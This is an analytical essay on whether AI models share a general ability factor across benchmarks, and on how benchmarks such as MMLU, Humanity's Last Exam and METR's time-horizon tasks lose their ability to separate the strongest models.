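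A total score can also exclude the wrong people when the test weights one ability heavily. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman used the Stanford–Binet, a highly verbal intelligence test, to select gifted children for a long-term study. Luis Alvarez and William Shockley both scored below his cut-off and later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Lubinski and Benbow are confident that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both men. They estimate that modern talent searches, which test mathematical and verbal reasoning, still miss about half of the top 1% in spatial ability.

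## Whether AI systems share a general factor, and whether it weakens in stronger models

If AI models' abilities are uneven, choosing a model by its average score over many benchmarks carries the same risk as admitting children to a gifted programme by total score. To measure this unevenness, researchers have treated each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, and run the same factor analyses that psychologists run on people. They usually find a general factor that looks stronger than the human one. It is much harder to establish whether this factor weakens among the best models, because there are few of them and their scores are close together.

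### Models as test-takers

Many AI models are near-copies of one another, unlike the children in a norming sample, who are separate people. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of open models, many of them adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A popular base model therefore counts many times, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing entries that were too similar. They got much the same results when they kept 2,415, so near-copies probably did not create the general factor in their data.

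The trend over time is a bigger problem. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated among models from the same year, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. From one year to the next, the average on both rises from 30 to 70. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from the two years, the gap between the years adds 400 (the square of half the gap) to each benchmark's variance, and differences within a year add 100. The benchmarks then correlate at 400/500, or 0.80, even though they are unrelated within each year.

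The trend is still real progress, and a buyer can rely on it when comparing an old model with a new one. But a buyer choosing between current models needs to know whether, within a generation, models that are stronger in one ability also tend to be stronger in others.

A general factor among models also partly reflects what developers choose to work on. If every developer works on the same benchmarks, scores on all of them rise together even if the underlying skills have nothing in common. A developer that concentrates on programming will produce models that depart from this pattern. The general factor could therefore change within a year if developers' priorities did.

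### How strong the factor is

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac used 12 tests and found a general factor that, according to Krakauer, accounted for about 66% of the variance, along with a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills the models acquired from their training data.

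The research group Epoch AI later compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a benchmark makes only a modest difference. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover models from many years, and that benchmarks covering only recent models may rank those models differently.

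*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most informative recent analysis. It uses a leaderboard from July 2026 on which one company ran all the tests in the same way. The 12 benchmarks included science questions, programming, and tasks that imitate paid professional work. The analysis covers the 96 model configurations with complete scores. Each configuration is a model run at a particular level of reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first principal component explained 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, but its scores come from the same leaderboard company, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

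In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. The higher share in models does not show that they are more general than people, because a leaderboard can include small, cheap models alongside the best in the world, and a wide range of ability raises correlations. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to professors would also produce a very strong general factor.

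### Removing release date and size

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five of a core set:

- MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects
- GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems
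- MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems
- HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions

The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a benchmark's scores. With this trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. This is good evidence that the general factor is more than a time trend. The true figure may be somewhat lower than 77%, because benchmark scores often rise along an S-shaped curve, and a straight line would leave some of that trend in the data.

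Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied open models on 19 varied reasoning tasks. When he removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers rarely publish the size of the best commercial models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead, and the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% confidence interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so it is unclear how much of the factor release date explains.

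### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a general factor leaves unexplained. The first component, the general factor, captured only about half the variance in a set of benchmarks that also covered video, visual puzzles and computer use. A second, much smaller component had positive weights on benchmarks of office work or computer use, and negative weights on video, visual prediction and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

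This component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of the most similar models, which may have made models from the same family look more alike than they are. But *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a related pattern without filling in any scores. Among 34 models from ten developers, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, correlated at 0.72 with those on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. Anthropic's models averaged 6.9 points lower on the science questions than their coding scores predicted, and Google's averaged 5.5 points higher.

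These profiles are not very stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points lower in science than its coding score predicted, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3.5 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points towards science when it used more computation to answer each question. A profile can therefore depend on how people run a model as well as how its developer trained it.

Epoch AI uses Claudiness to compare two explanations of the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent." In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines performance on many tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because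 Anthropic's work on coding and computer use did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

If the explanation is contingent, a model's good results in mathematics are weak evidence of how it will do on a task that no developer has worked on. Correlations among popular benchmarks can't show whether the explanation is contingent, because developers work on all of them. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, but outsiders rarely know what that data contained.

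A model could have dozens of small strengths and weaknesses that no short list of factors would describe. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares 14 models on 950 metrics and finds that the first component explains 80% of the variance, against 9% in randomly shuffled data. The remaining differences were about three times as large as typical measurement error, so they were mostly real, but they were spread over many small components instead of forming a second factor.

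### The fall from 92% to 64%

Krakauer's comparison of four periods is the main evidence that the general factor has weakened. It leaves out GPQA Diamond, which few early models were tested on. Krakauer also estimated how large the first component's share would be if the benchmarks were unrelated, by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. The last column gives the share that the first component reached in 5% of those shuffles.

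| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Reached by 5% of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | – |

The last period began with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models are good at tasks that need a long search, such as competition mathematics, while other models rely more on recall. He interprets the decline as a sign that developers' designs are becoming less alike.

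Four models are far too few to support the final figure of 64%. If scores are normally distributed, the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks in a sample of four is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. With four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, because chance makes some of the scores correlate. The 64% is therefore about what we would expect if the general factor had disappeared, but a sample this small could also produce it if the factor were still strong. Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that the shuffling test can't be applied to this period.

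The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has somewhat better support. On the core set of five benchmarks, the fall was from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. In both periods the factor was much stronger than in shuffled data, so models released within months of one another share a general factor. It is less clear whether that factor weakened. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models differs from one of 0.73 among seven by only about 0.8 standard errors. Averaging over several pairs reduces the uncertainty only a little, because they all involve the same few models.

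Krakauer also added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. On the four benchmarks, its share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This is weak evidence against fragmentation, because the early models keep the correlations high however the later ones score. A statistical test found a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004), but the test assumes the steps can be freely reordered, and they can't, because each step reuses almost all the models from the one before.

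On the five benchmarks, the first component also rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the analysis. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation" and links it to models that use tools and long reasoning. But removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set shifts the component by 5.6 degrees, while removing a model shifts it by 1.9 degrees on average, so most of the rotation comes from this one unusual model.

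### Why the tests for a second factor settle little

Krakauer's shuffling test could hardly have found a significant second factor, so the fact that it never finds one doesn't show that the models have only one general ability. The variances of the components must add up to the number of benchmarks. In the core set of five benchmarks, the first component takes 4.50, which leaves 0.50 for the other four. The second component would need more than 1.48 to pass the test. For the same reason, the test could not have found a significant second factor in six of the seven analyses in Krakauer's appendix. In the seventh, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component reached 1.49 and needed 1.92.

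Zhu's larger sample has a milder version of the problem. The first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, so a second would need 1.57 of the remaining 2.47, or nearly two-thirds. It reached 0.91. Zhu therefore also predicted models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the other 11. For the four benchmarks of professional work, a simple average predicted 77% of the variance and three factors predicted 81%. The gain was small but statistically reliable, and it also appeared for the other benchmarks. The simple average did better than the three factors when the prediction methods were based on decision trees, although these methods were less accurate overall. One number captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all.

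Krakauer also concludes that models specialise beneath the general factor, with strength in one area coming at the expense of another, but his method would produce a similar result whether or not abilities compete. After he removed the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and their average was −0.24. The first component is close to a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting an average leaves remainders that add up to zero. If one remainder is high, the others must be lower on average, so correlations among five remainders will average about −0.25. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, every correlation was positive.

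After the first component is removed, GSM8K correlates with HumanEval, and MATH with GPQA Diamond. Krakauer calls these groups execution and reasoning. They could instead be easier and harder benchmarks, since the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, are in different groups. Models improve on easy tests first, which is enough to make tests of similar difficulty correlate more closely. Kearns's second factor also depended most on some of the harder tasks.

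### Narrower ranges and crowded scores

Even if the correlations did fall after March 2024, the cause could be that the later models differed less in overall ability (range restriction), not that their abilities had separated. Suppose one shared ability accounts for 0.90 of the variance in every benchmark, so that any two benchmarks correlate at 0.90. If a later group of models has half the standard deviation in that ability, the shared variance falls to a quarter of its earlier value, or 0.225. The other 0.10 of the variance stays the same, so the correlation falls to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.10), or 0.69.

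| Spread in shared ability | Correlation between benchmarks | First component's share of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 92.5% |
| Half | 0.69 | 76.9% |
| One-third | 0.50 | 62.5% |

These shares are close to Krakauer's 92%, 80% and 64%, even though the example changes only how much the models differ in overall ability. There are signs that the range of ability also narrowed among Krakauer's models. Krakauer's overall scale runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest. The period that began in March 2023 includes Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58. The last period has only four models, and two of them, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, are at 100.

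High scores also lower the measured correlations between benchmarks. Between the second and third periods, the models' average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. Near a benchmark's maximum, chance and faulty questions account for more of the remaining differences between models, so the benchmark's reliability (the correlation between two equivalent versions of it) falls. If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.5 among the strongest models, abilities that correlate at 0.90 will produce scores that correlate at only 0.45.

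A logit transformation, which magnifies differences near 0% and 100%, does not reliably solve this. In Kearns's data, it reduced the largest factor's share of the shared variance from 72% to 41%, and the next two factors had 37% and 14%. In Zhu's data, the same kind of transformation increased the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. An apparent weakening of the general factor could therefore come from the choice of scale.

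In Amin's example of lost range among newer models, the five best at coding were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spanned 9.1 points in science, on GPQA Diamond. That science spread need not indicate specialisation at the top, because it is, if anything, smaller than expected. Across all 34 models, science scores typically differed by 8.2 points from what coding scores predicted, and five models with that much scatter would span about 19 points on average.

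A more puzzling result is that two rankings of open models agree closely overall but not at the top. Hardy and colleagues compared models' leaderboard ranks with their ranks on an estimated general factor, after allowing for differences between contributors and training methods. The rankings correlated at 0.86. If they agreed equally well at every level, about half of the models in the top 1% of one ranking would also be in the top 1% of the other. Only one model was, whereas 64% of the models in the bottom 1% of one ranking were also in the bottom 1% of the other.

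Real specialisation at the top could produce this asymmetry. It could also arise if people tuned their models for the leaderboard's six benchmarks, in which case the leading entries would be the best adapted to the leaderboard rather than the most able. Hardy and colleagues' results make this second explanation plausible. For example, training on instructions greatly raised the part of the score specific to an instruction-following benchmark and lowered the part specific to a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Under either explanation, a place at the very top of such a leaderboard is poor evidence of general ability.

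### Unevenness that all models share

The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for rating what each test question demands, objects to using factor analysis on AI systems at all. An ability that almost every model in a generation has, or that almost none has, can't explain differences between them, so it won't appear as a factor. The team also argues that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three abilities while describing their performance as jagged, meaning superb on some tasks and poor on others that seem easier.

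The first part of this objection is right, but models can be uneven and still share a general factor. Suppose every model scores 50 points higher on science questions than on visual puzzles, and the better models are better at both. The scores would correlate perfectly and a single factor would explain all the differences between models, yet every model would be very uneven. Factor analysis rescales each benchmark around its own average, which removes the 50-point gap. A strong general factor therefore means that models differ from one another mainly in overall level, even if each is much better at some tasks than at others.

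The ADeLe Team instead chose 18 abilities in advance, rated how much of each a question requires, and measured how a model's success falls as the demands rise. The resulting profiles predicted fairly well which questions 15 models would get right, including questions from unfamiliar tasks. The method can detect a weakness that every model shares if the ability involved is on the list. But the list draws on theories of human thinking, so it could miss a distinction that matters only for machines.

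Adding people to the comparison also exposes weaknesses that AI systems share. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. No single ranking can reproduce both patterns. A statistical model from 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one, and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the AI systems. These scores correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best AI systems score higher than every human group on science but still lower than the experts on puzzles.

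The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability model did, which is good evidence that people and AI systems can't be placed on a single scale. The exact number of abilities is less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation settled on one set of abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. One of the abilities may also be an artifact of which models took which tests, since the newest models hadn't taken most of the older question-answering tests. The results show that strong AI systems are uneven in a different way from people, but not that abilities separate as AI systems improve.

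In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligent beings cannot all be ranked on a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There is no neutral way to list or weight the many possible goals and environments, so a person might rank above a machine under one set of weights and below it under another that is just as reasonable. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that hardly any person would make.

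The choice of weights has little effect when the abilities are closely correlated. Suppose we split 12 benchmarks like Zhu's into two sets of six and average each set. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at about 0.78, the two averages correlate at about 0.95, even though they share no benchmarks. Different weights would put most current language models in nearly the same order, apart from those that are almost tied. When we compare people with machines, or use tasks far from the usual benchmarks, the correlations can be low or negative, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is then much stronger.

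They also draw a practical conclusion that the benchmark evidence supports. A bizarre mistake on an easy task does not show that a system lacks general ability, and a high score on an IQ test does not show that it has the abilities that go with such a score in people. IQ tests predict people's other abilities because of correlations that researchers have measured in people, so researchers have to measure those correlations again in AI systems and keep measuring them as the systems change.

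### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether abilities really separate among stronger models, researchers would need models released within a few months of one another, with only one version of each. They would also need at least two separate tests of each ability, all hard enough that even the best models fail a good share of the questions. If the strongest models are specialising, their scores on two programming tests should still correlate closely, while the correlation between programming and science scores weakens. Scores on the two programming tests will also stop correlating if the tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

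With results for individual questions, researchers could estimate each test's reliability and correct the correlations for it. They should also compare strong and weak groups that are equally spread out in overall ability, or fit a curved factor model like those psychologists use for people. Using questions that developers have never seen would reduce the effect of tuning for particular benchmarks. Giving older models the same hard tests would let researchers compare every period on the same scale.

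The hardest requirement to meet is the number of models. For one pair of benchmarks, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.90 to 0.70 requires about 46 models in each group. Zhu's data include 89 distinct models with complete scores, just short of the number needed for two such groups, and the models were not all released at the same time. Detecting a fall from 0.49 to 0.34, as in the example based on German children, would require nearly 480 models in each group. Using many benchmarks at once would reduce these numbers, but a weakening as mild as the human one could easily go undetected among AI systems.

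## How AI benchmarks stop separating the best models

A benchmark that is hard for today's best models may be too easy for their successors. The best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, when researchers published it in 2020. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

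### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score anyone could realistically get. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

Stagnation, in which models cluster below a benchmark's ceiling, can end when a new kind of model scores clearly higher. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say this happened on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Saturation, by contrast, lasts until someone changes the questions or the scoring.

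A benchmark can separate models even after they pass human level. If experts average 80% on a test of several thousand questions and three models score 85%, 90% and 95%, the test still ranks the models clearly. Five models could also be stuck at 60% on a test that experts find easy, in which case the test would fail to separate them even though they are below human level.

Saturation can also be good news. If a benchmark measures a skill well and every leading model answers nearly every question correctly, the models have probably mastered that skill.

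### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues took the five best scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. With the two scores written as fractions, s₁ and s₅, and m as the effective number of questions, the calculation is

standard error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

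saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues class 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

The index depends heavily on m. By default, m is the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark of 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the top scores are 95% and 92%, the standard error is then 7.8 percentage points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high saturation. If m is 400 instead, the same scores give a standard error of 1.7 points, an R of 1.72 and an index of 0.05, which is low saturation.

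| Questions | First and fifth scores | Effective number of questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% and 92% | 20 (default) | 0.86 |
| 400 | 95% and 92% | 400 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 95% and 92% | 100 (default) | 0.48 |
| 400 | 30% and 27% | 20 (default) | 0.96 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because a few of their benchmarks are so large that they would otherwise look unsaturated however close the scores were. There is also a statistical case for some reduction, since questions can resemble one another and scores vary with the wording of the prompt. But there is no reason the square root should be right for every benchmark, and it lets benchmarks count as saturated very easily. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the top model scores 95%, the fifth model can score almost five points lower and the benchmark still counts as highly saturated, although an ordinary significance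 test would easily separate the two models.

When Akhtar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same class out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the headline count of 29 largely results from the default setting. Using every question lowers every benchmark's index, so the count could only fall.

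The last row of the table shows another problem. Five models that score between 27% and 30% get a higher index than five that score between 92% and 95%, because the index measures only how close together the scores are. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. On some of the 29 benchmarks, scores may therefore have merely stopped rising before reaching the real ceiling.

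### What delays saturation

Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had a high saturation index. The share was 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Benchmarks with more questions had lower indices, partly because the formula takes the number of questions into account. In the table, going from 400 questions to 10,000 cuts the index from 0.86 to 0.48 even though the scores are the same. More questions let evaluators detect smaller differences, but adding questions that are far too easy is a very inefficient way to do this, just as it is when testing people.

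Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This is plausible because experts can write harder questions, but the two types differed so much in age that the effect of who wrote them is hard to separate from the effect of age.

The study also found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy does not prevent saturation. But they had only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The conclusion is probably still right in one respect, because keeping questions secret stops models from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the subject.

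Some benchmark scores plateau because the marking is faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. Getting better at programming would not raise a model's score on those tasks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

As MMLU became less useful, MMLU's lead author helped write a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed the exam's 2,500 questions, on subjects from Palmyrene script to hummingbird tendons. The organisers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly.

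The early scores were very low, partly because of this filter. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. Any model used to filter the questions had already failed each of them at least once, so its score is weak evidence of how hard the subject matter is. The best scores then rose quickly.

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% |
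| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 | 44.7% |
| October 2026, revised exam | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

The filter also tends to keep questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 90% of the others. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so about a third of the surviving questions are faulty. Expert reviewers can remove some of the faulty questions, but they have to find them among questions that few people can answer.

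In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's organisers checked questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If either figure is the true error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score well below 100% in those subjects.

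The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced the original with HLE-Diamond in October and now lists the original as a legacy evaluation (*Intelligence Benchmarking*, 2026). The 68% is not directly comparable with earlier scores. If 15% of the original answers were wrong and the revision only removed those questions, a model's score would rise from 44.7% to 52.6% without the model getting any better.

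HLE-Diamond still separates the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The gap between the first- and third-place scores is 3.7 ordinary standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce. The saturation index for those two scores is nonetheless 0.64 with the default setting, but it is practically zero with all 1,000 questions.

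Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 78% on the reasoning half of the exam but scored 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. The reasoning half could therefore saturate while the overall score still seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

Riemer and Peter argue that rising scores show only that developers have been preparing their models for the exam. Public questions do make this easier, but the scores alone can't show how much of the rise comes from such preparation. Evaluators would need fresh questions of the same difficulty to measure that. The exam's creators never intended a high score to prove general ability. Riemer and Peter quote them as saying that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

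### Lower scores without better measurement

Evaluators can make a benchmark look less saturated without learning more from it. The second version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, had 70 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts, and now reports scores on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra leads with 72%, which would be 84% on the full set if it also solved the 30 dropped questions. Dropping them saves money and widens the gaps between scores, but it increases the chance variation in those scores by the same proportion.

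Stricter scoring can also separate the top models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

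Much of that wider range comes from arithmetic. If a model must succeed on all of four independent attempts, a score of 96% becomes 85% and a score of 98% becomes 92%, and any error in the original scores grows too. The stricter score is still more useful to someone who needs a system to work every time. Repeated attempts also show whether a model fails at random or keeps failing on the same kind of task. Here, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

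### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and each benchmark covers only a few years of progress. So METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version.

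METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(horizon / length))).

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a b of 0.6 would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

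The curve has the same form as the Rasch model, apart from the slope b, but a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people, not on the models' results. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Horizons also vary by type of work, and METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

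On this scale, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its many successes on shorter tasks show that the horizon is at least several hours. Only the few long tasks it failed limit how much longer the horizon could be, so the upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate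 of 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

Choices in the analysis also affect results more for the most capable models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less.

METR gave its clearest statement of its task suite's limits on 8 May 2026, when it published its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

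### How well human time measures difficulty

Longer tasks extend the scale only if human time remains a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a model that allowed the relation between human time and AI difficulty to be nonlinear. Between about two and 30 minutes, the relation was nearly flat, so tasks that took people ten times as long were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

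The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR, however, thinks its human times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. The rate at which horizons doubled changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. So the trend is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model, unless the errors in human times differ between short and long tasks. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

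### The cost of human baselines

METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000 and take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Failed attempts would add to the cost without providing a completion time.

The cost is small for a large AI company, but finding the people is harder. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, because they might have to leave their jobs. The tasks also have to keep getting longer. Published estimates say the horizon doubles every four to seven months, so the human hours needed for a fixed number of tasks near it grow three- to eightfold each year.

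The alternative is to estimate how long people would take. Cotra notes that METR already did this more often for long tasks than for short ones, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. This resembles extending IQ norms beyond the people in the norming sample, in that the scale goes higher but its top depends on judgement.

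Cotra raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a team can usually split a months-long project into parts, while one person has to do a one-hour debugging job from start to finish. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing a project well is itself a long task. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would take.

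### Why a passed test cannot rule out a danger

AI developers use capability tests partly to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, they need a test that models with the capability would probably pass and models without it would probably fail. If 95% of models with the capability would pass and 95% of models without it would fail, a failure is 19 times as likely from a model without the capability as from one with it. A failure is then strong evidence that the capability is absent, provided that the evaluators gave the model suitable tools and enough time.

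Now suppose models have improved so much in general that 95% of those without the capability would pass, as would 99% of those with it. A pass is almost equally likely either way, so it is little evidence of either safety or danger. The evaluators know the model is good enough to pass, but they no longer know how much better it is than that.

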